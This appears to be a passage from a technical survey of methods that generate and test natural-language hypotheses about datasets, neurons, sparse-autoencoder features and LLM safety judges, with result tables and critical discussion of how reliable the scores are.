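| BERTopic | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 575 minutes | $11.02 |

The two expensive methods processed only 20,000 of the 114,000 speeches, and would have cost more on the full set. Without the step that compares three names for each feature, HypotheSAEs costs $0.15, less than BERTopic.

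HypoGeniC did better on one measure: its sentences explained 78 percent of the variation in restaurant ratings, against 76 percent for HypotheSAEs. But its most predictive sentences, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", essentially restate that the customer would give a low rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices. If the aim is to learn something from the data, it is reasonable to accept slightly lower accuracy in return for more specific findings.

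### A bank of hypotheses

HypoGeniC (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relies more on the language model. *HypoEval* (2025), which adapts the procedure to grading machine-written text, describes the steps. A language model reads a few labelled examples and writes an initial bank of hypotheses. The program goes through further examples, uses the highest-scoring hypotheses to predict each label, and updates their scores. The score rewards correct predictions and adds a bonus for hypotheses the program has seldom used, so that it tries them. The language model writes new hypotheses from a pool of wrongly predicted examples, and the program drops weak hypotheses to keep the bank within a size limit. The bank can also include hypotheses from published research, which make up as much as half of the final bank in *HypoEval*.

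ExperiGen, the two-agent system in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, adds a hypothesis to its bank only after a statistical test. When the bank is full, the system keeps the hypotheses that differ most from one another. The agent that proposes hypotheses reads the bank before each new attempt, so earlier findings can suggest later ones. For example, the system found that online arguments persuade more often when they make concessions and when they present a problem as a matter of degree. It then proposed that both work by widening the range of options the other person sees.

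There are two ways to predict from a bank of hypotheses. One is to have a language model pick the three hypotheses most relevant to an input, then predict the label from them and the input. The other is to fit a logistic regression with all the hypotheses as columns, as in the spam example. Only the second measures how well the hypotheses predict on their own, because in the first the language model also reads the input and can use knowledge that isn't in any of the hypotheses.

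The ExperiGen study tried both and reported the better result for each method. Its main comparison uses five tasks, such as detecting fake reviews and signs of stress. Each task has test data from the same source as the training data and from a different source. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with GPT-4o making the predictions.

| Method | Same source | Different source |
|---|---|---|
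| ExperiGen | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| HypoGeniC | 76.7 | 76.1 |
| HypotheSAEs | 69.9 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o with three examples, no hypotheses | 72.7 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o alone | 71.8 | 72.5 |

ExperiGen's hypotheses raise GPT-4o's score by about nine points, and the gain carries over to new sources. The new sources don't seem to be harder, though, since GPT-4o alone also does slightly better on them. HypotheSAEs does worse than GPT-4o does with no hypotheses, probably because these tasks have fewer than 1,000 examples, which is very few for training an autoencoder. On 40,000 speeches from Congress, HypotheSAEs scored 73.9 percent, HypoGeniC 72.6 and ExperiGen 79.4. Each research team found its own method to be the best, probably in part because of the choice of datasets.

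### Sentences against black-box models

For three tasks, the ExperiGen study also cites the accuracy of specialised black-box models, two of which are fine-tuned language models with 13 billion parameters. In each task, the model chooses between two items, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Task | ExperiGen | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| More persuasive tweet, same source | 67.0 | 80.9 |
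| More persuasive tweet, different source | 66.1 | 77.3 |
| More memorable image | 60.1 | 75.0 |
| AI-generated graphic design | 88.0 | 87.2 |

The black-box figures come from other studies, so the conditions may differ somewhat, but the gaps on tweets and images are too wide to dismiss. On tweets from the same source, ExperiGen is 17 points above guessing and the black-box model is 31 points above, so ExperiGen's sentences capture a little over half of what the black-box result shows to be predictable. On images they capture about 40 percent, and the other two hypothesis methods did no better than guessing.

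The sentences matched the black-box model only on graphic design, where GPT-4o alone already scored 84.75 percent. Sentences seem to do well where a language model could make most of the judgement unaided, and to fall behind where the black-box model has learned something hard to put into words. Three tasks are too few to be confident of that pattern.

### Finding rules that someone has planted

On real data, nobody knows how many true rules a method has missed. Researchers therefore also create data from rules of their own and count how many a method recovers. HypoBench, the 2025 benchmark that supplied the five tasks above, includes such datasets. On the easiest ones, the best model found 93.8 percent of the planted rules, but the share fell to 38.8 percent as the tasks became harder.

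*Searching for What Matters* (2026) sets a more demanding test, using tables of data instead of texts. Its 15 tasks contain 351 planted mechanisms in total, and each task has 53 to 65 variables and one to ten million rows. The system receives only the table and the name of the outcome, not the number of mechanisms. A typical claim would be that not having bought anything for more than 47 days raises a customer's probability of leaving by six percentage points. The claim must give the right variables, direction and conditions, and an effect size within 10 percent of the true value.

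The study's system, HypAgent, works in rounds. In each round it proposes six possible causes, picks the one that explains most of the remaining variation, and analyses the full table to turn that cause into a precise claim. It then subtracts what its accepted claims explain, so that one strong effect does not dominate every round. HypAgent recovered 51 percent of the mechanisms, and 47 percent of its claims were right, for an F1 of 0.49. The best competitor, the coding agent Claude Code, reached 0.35. A language model that read 1,000 rows but could not run any analysis reached 0.24.

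HypAgent missed 172 mechanisms. It overlooked the variable in only 53 of them, got the form of the relationship wrong in 87, and got only the size of the effect wrong in 32. Verbal rules in general can name the right variable and still fail. For example, "recent customers stay longer" would fail the test without a threshold and a number.

These scores may overstate the systems' ability, because Claude Opus 4.8 suggested the planted mechanisms and all the language-model systems ran on a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet may easily guess what Opus would suggest, which might explain why the model that ran no analysis still recovered a third of the planted mechanisms.

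### A predictive sentence can have its cause backwards

For 47 of the planted mechanisms, the overall trend is the opposite of the trend within every subgroup, which statisticians call *Simpson's reversal*. As an invented example, suppose a hospital calls some patients after they go home, mostly those who were seriously ill. The table shows how many patients had to return within 30 days.

| Patients | With a call | Without a call |
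|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Others | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

"Received a call" predicts a return to hospital, since patients who were called returned 15 percentage points more often overall. Yet in both groups, patients who received a call returned less often. If illness is the only other influence, 22.5 percent of the 200 patients would return if all were called and 30 percent if none were, so calls reduce returns by 7.5 points. Held-out data would show the same misleading pattern, and a larger sample would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

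A second predicate solves the problem here if the data include it. Including "was seriously ill" as another column in the regression makes the weight on calls negative.

*Searching for What Matters* can check such claims because its evaluator has the causal model that generated the data. The evaluator sets the variable to a chosen value, simulates 60,000 pairs of cases, and measures how the outcome changes. Simpson's reversals were among the hardest mechanisms for every system. A program that ranked variables by their correlation with the outcome recovered about 1 percent of all mechanisms, and almost none of its claims passed the evaluator's checks. Part of that failure is due to the strict format, which also requires claims to state conditions and effect sizes.

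Real data can cause the same kind of problem. One of the significant sentences that HypotheSAEs found in the speeches from Congress was "contains the phrase 'I ask unanimous consent'", which predicted that the speaker was a Republican. According to the ExperiGen study, this was because the majority party says the phrase more often, and 95 percent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the phrase predicted Democrats, so a rule based on it would have failed after the next change of majority.

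Experiments are the most reliable remedy. The headline data come from a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article, so the headlines caused the differences in clicks. But the website did not randomise the headlines' individual properties. A headline that mentions surprise may also be shorter or more emotional, and the regression can adjust only for the properties included as variables.

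The ExperiGen researchers worked with a large consumer brand to test one of their hypotheses, that a web form attracts more sign-ups if it is horizontally centred and has a soft shadow. Half of the visitors saw the new design, which received 15,100 sign-ups against 3,400 for the old one. The new design clearly worked better, but it combined both changes, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

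### Choosing among hypotheses with and without data

Experiments are expensive, so a system has to choose which of its hypotheses to test. Yang and Shi (2026) studied this choice in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, using hypotheses about the design of neural networks. They could check each hypothesis exactly because they used published tables that contain the result of every possible design. They also pre-registered their main tests, writing down the criteria for success before collecting the results.

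Their measure rewards hypotheses that are true and hard to guess. A panel of other language models estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a correction then brings these estimates into line with how often such claims are true. A claim with a corrected estimate of 30 percent adds 0.7 to the score if it is true and subtracts 0.3 if it is false.

The selection step that worked best used no data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted 30 claims, then in a second call picked ten that it believed but expected other models to doubt. Compared with asking for ten claims directly, this raised the score by 1.77 per set of ten and the share of true claims from 79 to 83 percent. However, the 240 claims that Sonnet kept over 24 runs included only 93 different ones. After allowing for this repetition, the 90 percent interval for the gain in score runs from 0.38 to 3.30. The gain is no longer statistically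 significant if Sonnet's own estimates replace the panel's.

Data helped in some cases. GPT-6 Astra could choose 100 measurements and see the results before writing its claims. It scored higher than when the values were shuffled or removed, so it was using the information in them. On one set of tables, the share of true claims rose from 90 to 95 percent, but asking for 40 claims in a single call scored about as well with two thirds of the tokens. On the other set, the share fell from 69 to 50 percent because the model made less obvious claims, which were more often false. An apparent benefit of measurements for the Claude models disappeared when Yang and Shi corrected a bias in their original metric.

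Asking a language model to judge the hypotheses worked badly. An optimiser adjusted the instructions for generating hypotheses until another model gave the results high marks for novelty and quality. The marks went up, but the share of true claims fell by 46 to 68 percent. The new instructions had ruled out, as too obvious, the two kinds of claim that were most often true. This was a single run of the optimiser, and all the claims concerned neural networks, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for hypotheses about text.

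## How can one describe what a single part of a model responds to?

A neuron, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, can process any text, so a researcher can write new text to test a description of what it responds to, whereas a researcher describing a difference between two collections of text has only the texts in them. Singh and colleagues' method, Summarize and Score (SASC), uses new text to test descriptions. It works on any text module and needs only the module's inputs and outputs.

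To find phrases that draw a strong response, SASC splits a corpus, a large collection of text, into three-word phrases and runs every distinct phrase through the module. It then picks 30 at random from the 50 phrases with the highest responses, so that the summary does not rest on a few extreme cases. A language model (GPT-3 in the original experiments) summarises the 30 phrases into five candidate explanations.

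GPT-3 then writes 20 new sentences for each candidate, ten that fit the explanation and ten that do not. The program runs the sentences through the module and calculates:

score = (mean response to fitting text − mean response to other text) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the module's responses to the corpus. If the mean responses are 0.9 and 0.3 and σ is 0.4, the score is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 1.5, so text that fits the explanation raises the mean response by 1.5 standard deviations. Dividing by σ makes scores comparable between modules whose responses have different scales. The program returns the candidate with the highest score.

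The language model writes text to fit the explanation, and the module's response to that text determines the score, so no interpreter has to judge whether the explanation is true of a text. Poor examples can therefore give a good explanation a low score. The language model's "unrelated" sentences can also distort the comparison if they are strange, so Singh and colleagues suggest that ordinary sentences from a corpus could replace them.

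They also state two limits. SASC assumes that one concise description fits the module, which isn't true of a neuron that fires for several unrelated things. It also describes only the strongest responses. If a neuron responds strongly to "stop" and weakly to every other verb of movement, SASC will probably report "stop". Separately, three-word phrases can't reveal a response to a word's position in a text or to something several sentences earlier.

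### Fifty-four modules with known answers

To measure how often SASC finds the right explanation, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial modules from datasets that Zhong and colleagues had collected. Each module has a key phrase, such as "related to math", and returns a higher number the closer a text's embedding is to the phrase's embedding. The table gives the percentage of modules for which the researchers, checking by hand, found that SASC's explanation meant essentially the same as the key phrase.

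| Condition | SASC | Summary only, without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases from the module's own dataset | 88 | 75 |
| Phrases from another dataset, chosen at random | 67 | 54 |
| Random noise added to the responses | 68 | 46 |

The noise was three times as large as the usual variation in the module's responses, but it affected only the summarising step. The scoring step could still separate good candidates from bad ones, which may be why it helped most in that condition. Explanations with higher scores were also more often correct, so a low score is some evidence that an explanation is wrong. Wrong explanations were typically too general, such as "language" for a module whose key phrase was "ungrammatical".

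The figure for a real neuron would probably be lower than 88 percent. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, note that the phrases came from the same datasets as the key phrases, which may inflate the results. Nobody has a corpus like that for a neuron whose function is unknown. Each artificial module also had a short description by design, so the test did not cover modules that lack one.

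Singh and colleagues then used SASC to describe entries in a learned dictionary of activations from BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Such dictionaries were a forerunner of sparse autoencoders. Other researchers had already labelled some of the entries by hand. SASC's explanation scored higher than the human label in 61 percent of cases, with a mean score of 1.6 standard deviations against 1.0 for the human labels. There were only 31 human labels, though, and if the two kinds were equally good, SASC would still score higher on at least 19 of them about one time in seven. The comparison also favours SASC because SASC chooses its explanation using the same score. Some human labels, such as "repetitive structure detector", describe a pattern that is hard to turn into ten example sentences, and they may score badly for that reason alone.

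The researchers also checked the explanations without using the score. They trained simple classifiers on the dictionary entries and read the explanations of the 25 entries with the largest weights. For sorting news by topic, 96 percent of the explanations were relevant to the task ("professional sports teams", for example), compared with only 35 percent for recognising emotions in tweets.

### Testing explanations on people

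Singh and colleagues also applied SASC to fitted models of brain regions. The data came from three people who each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. For each *voxel*, a small block of brain tissue, they fitted a regression that predicts its response from a language model's representation of the story. They ran SASC on 1,500 of these regressions. For one voxel, the phrases with the highest predicted responses included "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake", and SASC's explanation was "food preparation".

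The average score was 1.27 standard deviations, but it measures only how well the explanations fit the regressions. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested the explanations on the brain itself. For 17 chosen voxels in each of three people, a language model wrote stories in which each paragraph centred on the explanation for one voxel. The three people then returned to the scanner, which recorded their responses as they read the stories. If an explanation is right, its voxel should respond more during its paragraph than during the others.

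The response rose in 41 of the 51 voxels. The average rise across all 51 was 0.198 standard deviations. The researchers estimate a maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels, so the explanations produced about a quarter to a half of the possible effect.

When Antonello and colleagues looked into the failures, they found that the paragraphs matched their explanations and that the regressions predicted a higher response to them, so they concluded that the errors were mostly in the regressions. A regression can predict new recordings well and still be wrong about what drives a voxel. They also fitted a second regression using a different language model and compared how the two ranked the same phrases. Voxels for which the rankings agreed were much more likely to respond as predicted.

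Researchers can use the same procedure to look for what distinguishes similar regions. Three areas of the brain are known to respond to places, and in one person, a paragraph written for any of them raised the response in all three. The researchers then searched for explanations that should raise the response in one area and lower it in the other two. "Location names" worked for one area and "unappetizing foods" for another, but the third explanation, about spatial directions, still raised the response in all three. The phrase "unappetizing foods" separates the second area from its neighbours but doesn't summarise what that area does, so a reader needs to know whether a description covers what a region responds to in general or only how it differs from similar regions.

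For small, previously unmapped areas in the front of the brain, the researchers kept only candidates for which the two regressions agreed. Results varied between people. In one person, 47 of 73 areas responded significantly to their explanations, but in another only 21 of 128 did.

Even a successful test doesn't show how broad the explanation should be. One voxel's explanation was "birthdays", but the researchers think it more plausible that the voxel responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. A story about a birthday would raise the response in either case. Telling the two apart would require a story about a social gathering that isn't a birthday.

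### Explaining every neuron in GPT-2

Most later work on neurons and features follows a different recipe, from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which Bills and colleagues published in 2023. It replaces the new text with a prediction task. Atkinson and Feucht describe the steps:

1. **Explain.** The program runs GPT-2 XL, the model under study, on 50,000 excerpts and picks the 20 that activate a neuron most. GPT-4 reads them, with the neuron's activation for each token, and writes a short explanation.
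2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives the explanation and other excerpts, without the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token.
3. **Score.** The program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 if the prediction is useless.

An explanation that is too broad can still get a fairly high correlation. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for this work, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explanation is "the word stop", and the test text is "Don't stop before the bus stop over there". The true activations for the eight words might be 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, while the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Half of the words the explanation picks out are wrong, yet the correlation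 is 0.65.

OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. According to OpenAI, most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, and explanations of larger models scored much lower. Scores rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

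These scores mostly come from a favourable test. A neuron fires so rarely that random text may contain no example, so the researchers mixed random excerpts with ones that activate it strongly. Even then, neurons in one layer averaged only 0.147. The researchers then looked for weighted combinations of that layer's neurons that would be easier to explain. The program wrote an explanation for a random combination, adjusted the weights to match the simulated activations more closely, and repeated both steps, which raised the average score to 0.718. Because this method adjusts the combination to suit the explanation, it does not show that GPT-2 uses these combinations. It does suggest that explanations are poor partly because they describe single neurons, which is also the reason for using sparse autoencoders.

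A stricter test replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs, and measures how much the model's next-word predictions change. This takes too much computation for routine use, and Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable substitute. However, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found high error rates even among the most confident explanations. OpenAI's page also notes that the explanations cover only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

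### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the language model must predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ask yes-or-no questions instead. A sparse autoencoder's feature is zero on nearly all tokens, so knowing when it is active matters more than knowing how strongly.

In *detection*, the scorer (a language model) reads an explanation and several whole excerpts and decides which of them activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are in the right places. An explanation that names the right words but not their context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. For example, if a feature responds to "stop" only in some contexts, the explanation "the word stop" could still do well on fuzzing, because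 every correct mark would be on "stop".

EleutherAI's version of detection uses 50 excerpts that activate the feature, five from each tenth of the range of activations, and 20 random excerpts that do not. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on the activating excerpts and its accuracy on the others. A scorer that labels every excerpt as activating would be right on 71 percent of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent.

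EleutherAI compared the costs at the prices of July 2024. The scoring rows in the table assume five test excerpts per feature.

| Task | Prompt tokens per feature | Cost per million features, GPT-4o mini | Cost per million features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the explanation | 963 | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing | 778 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation | 24,075 | $4,700 | $96,000 |

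The scores that take less compute agree only partly with simulation. The average of detection and fuzzing had a correlation of 0.61 with it. In EleutherAI's tests of fuzzing, the scorers were very bad at recognising wrongly placed marks. The group also tried a test close to SASC's, in which a language model writes ten texts that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of explanations, the texts did not activate it.

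Explanations also depend on which examples the explainer sees. Those based only on the strongest activations were often too narrow, and EleutherAI got higher scores by sampling from the whole range. Paulo and colleagues found that sampling evenly across the range can instead produce explanations too vague to be useful. Typical results are moderate. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing on features of the language model Llama 3.2 1B.

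### Labelling features in 2026

Researchers still use the same basic loop in 2026, with better models and more careful choices of examples. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a program sorts documents into bins by how strongly they activate a feature, with a separate bin for documents that don't activate it at all. It samples from every bin, crops each document around the token that activates the feature most, and marks every token whose activation is above 10 percent of the feature's maximum. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes a description of at most 20 words from ten such documents. To test the description, the same model guesses which bin each of 50 documents came from, and the score is the correlation between the guessed and true rankings. This score keeps some of the information about activation strength that yes-or-no scores lose.

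*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two language models from different developers, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Small, and has each test the other's descriptions. This guards against a model interpreting its own vague wording better than another reader would. The examples used to write a description come from different articles than those used to test it. The test also includes difficult negatives, which are excerpts where the feature does not fire but a similar feature does. For example, a description that names only the word "stop" would pass a test with random negatives, because they rarely contain the word, but it would wrongly predict that the feature fires on a negative containing "bus stop".

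Many labels are published on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature. Their quality varies. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's label for one GPT-2 feature, number 2771, is a statement that no pattern activates "Neuron 4". The feature's page lists no score for this label, but visitors can generate a new label with a newer model.

Some researchers now give the whole task to an agent. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), the agent proposes hypotheses about a feature, tests and ranks them, and uses the ranking to write a better one. According to the agent's instructions, this takes an estimated 10 to 15 minutes per feature. A single agent would need 19 to 29 years for a million features, so this approach suits a small number of features that are already of interest. Other researchers translate a whole list of activations into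 text instead of labeling features one by one.

### Can the scores be trusted?

A score should depend on the feature and its description, not on incidental choices in the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed one such choice at a time and measured the share of variation in scores that came from consistent differences between features. A value near 1 means a feature keeps its score under the change, and they call values below 0.5 poor. The table shows their results for Apertus-8B, an open language model.

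| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable measure, but even its scores changed almost completely with a new random draw of examples. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, and rephrasing an explanation could change its score. Scores may reasonably differ on a new collection of texts, since a feature for program code will look different on Wikipedia, but they should not change much on a new random draw from the same collection. Averages over many features were much more stable, so scores can be informative about a whole dictionary of features while being nearly useless for choosing its ten best.

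The way a test is built can also let a scorer find the right answers without using the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2. The website crops each activating excerpt to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the strongest activation nearly always falls on the ninth token. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the explanations.

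Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program code. If the wrong marks were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. However, a rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, and it does not depend on their reconstructed positions. OpenAI's data has a similar flaw because each neuron's strongest excerpts come first in the file. Predicting activity only in the first five excerpts gave a correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulation.

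None of this proves that the language models used the shortcut. In the few fuzzing cases where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely gave the same answer as the rule. Chen also tested a scorer on ordinary text cut at random points, where position is almost no help in predicting activations. The scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the right explanations and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones, so the explanations do contain information. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best result that a rule can achieve without the explanation.

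### What a feature causes

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test a description of the text that activates a feature. For some features, the effect on the model's output is easier to describe. EleutherAI found a feature in the language model Pythia that was active on function words and punctuation with nothing obvious in common. But it made "her", "she" and "herself" more likely to come next. "Promotes female pronouns" is a short and accurate description, but detection would score it poorly, because the scorer would look for female pronouns in the text where the feature is active.

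Paulo and colleagues therefore propose *intervention scoring*. They strengthen the feature while the model generates text, then give that text to a second language model. The score is how much more likely the description is under the second model given this text than given text from the unaltered model. A very strong intervention could make the first model repeat a single word, which would be easy to describe, so one should compare only interventions of the same strength.

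Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that describes both the text that activates a feature and the effect of changing that feature. The agent tries short texts that it chooses itself instead of scanning a large corpus, which requires much less computation. Among the features for which both descriptions were reliable, the two differed in meaning for 70.7 percent, so most of these features need separate descriptions of what activates them and what they do.

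## How can a whole model's decision rule be written down from its behaviour?

Researchers can describe a model without looking inside it by running it on many inputs, recording its answers and searching for sentences that predict those answers. The search needs a proposer and a verifier, as it does when comparing two collections of text, but the sentences have to match the model's answers, including its mistakes, instead of the true labels.

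As with a single neuron, a researcher can run the model on new text written to decide between two candidate rules. The description still covers only the kinds of input someone thought to try.

### Finding the instruction behind a set of examples

*iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022) is an early version of this search. Given examples such as "2 5 → 7" and "3 1 → 4", it looks for an instruction, such as "Add the inputs", that makes the examples most probable under a fixed language model. In the main experiments, the outputs came from datasets with known rules. If the outputs came from another model, the instruction would describe that model.

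The search has three steps, and the program repeats them until the score stops improving:

1. **Propose.** GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, reads a few examples followed by an unfinished sentence such as "To compute the output from the input," and writes several endings.
2. **Rank.** The program puts each candidate instruction together with every example and adds up the log-probabilities that GPT-J assigns to the resulting texts. It keeps the best few.
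3. **Explore.** The program cuts each surviving candidate at a random point, and GPT-J writes new endings. "Combine the numbers" might become "Combine both arguments".

The table shows how often the top-ranked instruction contained a keyword for the right rule, such as "add" or "sum". AutoPrompt is an older method that swaps individual words to improve the score and usually produces an incoherent string. In the last column, GPT-J proposes instructions once, with no ranking or exploration.

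| Tasks | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | Single proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and number properties | 60% | 13% | 3% |
| Language tasks, first collection | 37% | 7% | 1% |
| Language tasks, second collection | 28% | 8% | 1% |

The keyword test is lenient. "Create a function named 'sum" counts as a correct description of addition.

The ranking step works only if GPT-J has to rely on the instruction. Singh and colleagues scored the rankings by the average of 1/rank for the first correct candidate, which is 1 if the top candidate is always right. When they added solved examples to the ranking prompt, the score on the number tasks fell from 0.56 to 0.07, probably because GPT-J could work out the task from the examples, so the wording of the instruction hardly mattered.

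iPrompt also cannot find a rule that its language model is unable to follow. The researchers gave several models the prompt "Return the ___ of the inputs" with different words in the gap. Small models failed whichever word they received, while GPT-J and GPT-3 were accurate only with the right one. If a black-box model has learned something that no available interpreter can apply, no instruction will score well, however true it is.

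An instruction can also score well without stating a rule. On one collection of film reviews, iPrompt's "To summarize this review!" helped GPT-3 tell positive reviews from negative ones better than comparable human-written prompts did, although it does not mention the distinction. In another experiment, iPrompt compared chemical compounds that are toxic to a particular biological target with compounds that are not. The top instruction mentioned toxicity in 67 percent of runs, and never in a control without the examples. This shows that iPrompt can recover the label, but "Answer yes if the compound is toxic" does not explain what makes a compound toxic, because the language model supplies that knowledge itself.

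### Explaining a judge's verdicts one at a time

The same problem arises with an *LLM-as-a-judge*, a large language model (LLM) that developers use to evaluate text against some criterion, for instance by flagging harmful requests. The rule "flags whatever is harmful" may agree with most of a judge's verdicts, but a developer wants to know exactly which requests the judge counts as harmful. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes two algorithms for this. CLoVE explains single verdicts, and GloVE condenses the explanations into a short list of rules.

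Their example is the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which a judge wrongly flags as harmful. CLoVE explains the verdict as follows:

1. A separate language model, the generator, argues for each possible verdict and reduces its arguments to short concepts. For "harmful", these include "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery". For "harmless", they include "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".
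2. An older method called LIME finds the words that influenced the judge. It removes words from the question at random, runs the judge on each version and estimates how much each word matters. Here "cut off" pushes towards "harmful", and "fish" and "cooking" towards "harmless".
3. Another language model checks whether the influential words support each concept, and the program drops the concepts they don't support.

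The result is "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry." The DESPITE part helps repair the judge, since it points to an exception that the criteria should contain.

Gajcin and colleagues write that CLoVE verifies that its concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", but the algorithm does not do this. LIME runs the judge on text with altered words, and the final check tests only whether those words fit the concept. A direct test would change the concept itself, for example by asking how to fillet the fish instead, and then check whether the judge still flags the question.

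*GIFT* (2026) puts an image classifier's decision rules into words and tests them. It starts from edited images that change the classifier's decision, and vision-language models describe the edits. It then combines these descriptions into general rules and edits more images to measure each rule's causal effect.

### Merging the explanations into a policy

GloVE treats the explanations as a network in which each concept is a node and a link joins any two concepts that appear on opposite sides of the same explanation. In each round, the program picks a cluster of similar concepts that support the same verdict, and a language model suggests several labels for it. A tool called FactReasoner then estimates the probability that each concept entails each label. The program keeps the label that the most concepts entail with a probability above a threshold *t*, and merges those concepts into it. The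 label takes over all their links.

After the last round, each remaining concept becomes a rule of the form "harmful IF *u* DESPITE *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ". The program applies a rule to new text only if *u* and at least one of the *v*'s are present. So "harmful if violence, despite a culinary context" would not apply to a violent request unrelated to cooking, unless another concept on its DESPITE list were present. Most readers would take "despite" as a concession and assume the rule covers that request too.

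The study calls the final summary "provably faithful", and the proof consists of two lemmas about merging. One establishes that merging preserves links: if two concepts stood on opposite sides of an explanation, the labels that replace them are still linked. The other gives a lower bound on the probability of a merged concept after *N* rounds:

P(merged concept) > tᴺ × (sum of the probabilities of the original concepts)

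With *t* = 0.9 and five rounds, tᴺ is 0.59. Adding the concepts' probabilities is valid only if the original concepts never occur together, but "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry" both describe the question about fish. For two overlapping concepts with a probability of 0.7 each, the bound after one round would be 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

The two lemmas cover only the step from the individual explanations to the summary. Even where they hold, the explanations may not give the judge's real reasons, and its verdicts could contradict every rule in the list.

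Gajcin and colleagues measured how well the rules predict the verdicts of two judges that screen for harmful content, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard. The table gives the rules' fidelity to each judge. GELPE is an earlier method that builds a decision tree from influential words.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | Llama Guard, GloVE | Llama Guard, GELPE |
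|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| OpenAI moderation data | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The highest figures are the least informative because they come from HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AgentHarm, which consist mostly of harmful requests. A competent judge flags nearly all of these, so the rule "always flag" would also do well. On the other four datasets, GloVE's fidelity averages 0.78 for Granite Guardian and 0.65 for Llama Guard. GELPE sometimes matches or beats GloVE on Llama Guard, but that comparison is partly misleading. On XSTest, where many prompts only sound dangerous, GELPE's F1 was 0.08, which suggests that its rules picked out almost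 none of the prompts that Llama Guard flagged. Small gaps in the table also mean little, because GloVE's fidelity on the same dataset and judge differed by up to 0.09 between the main comparison and a later experiment.

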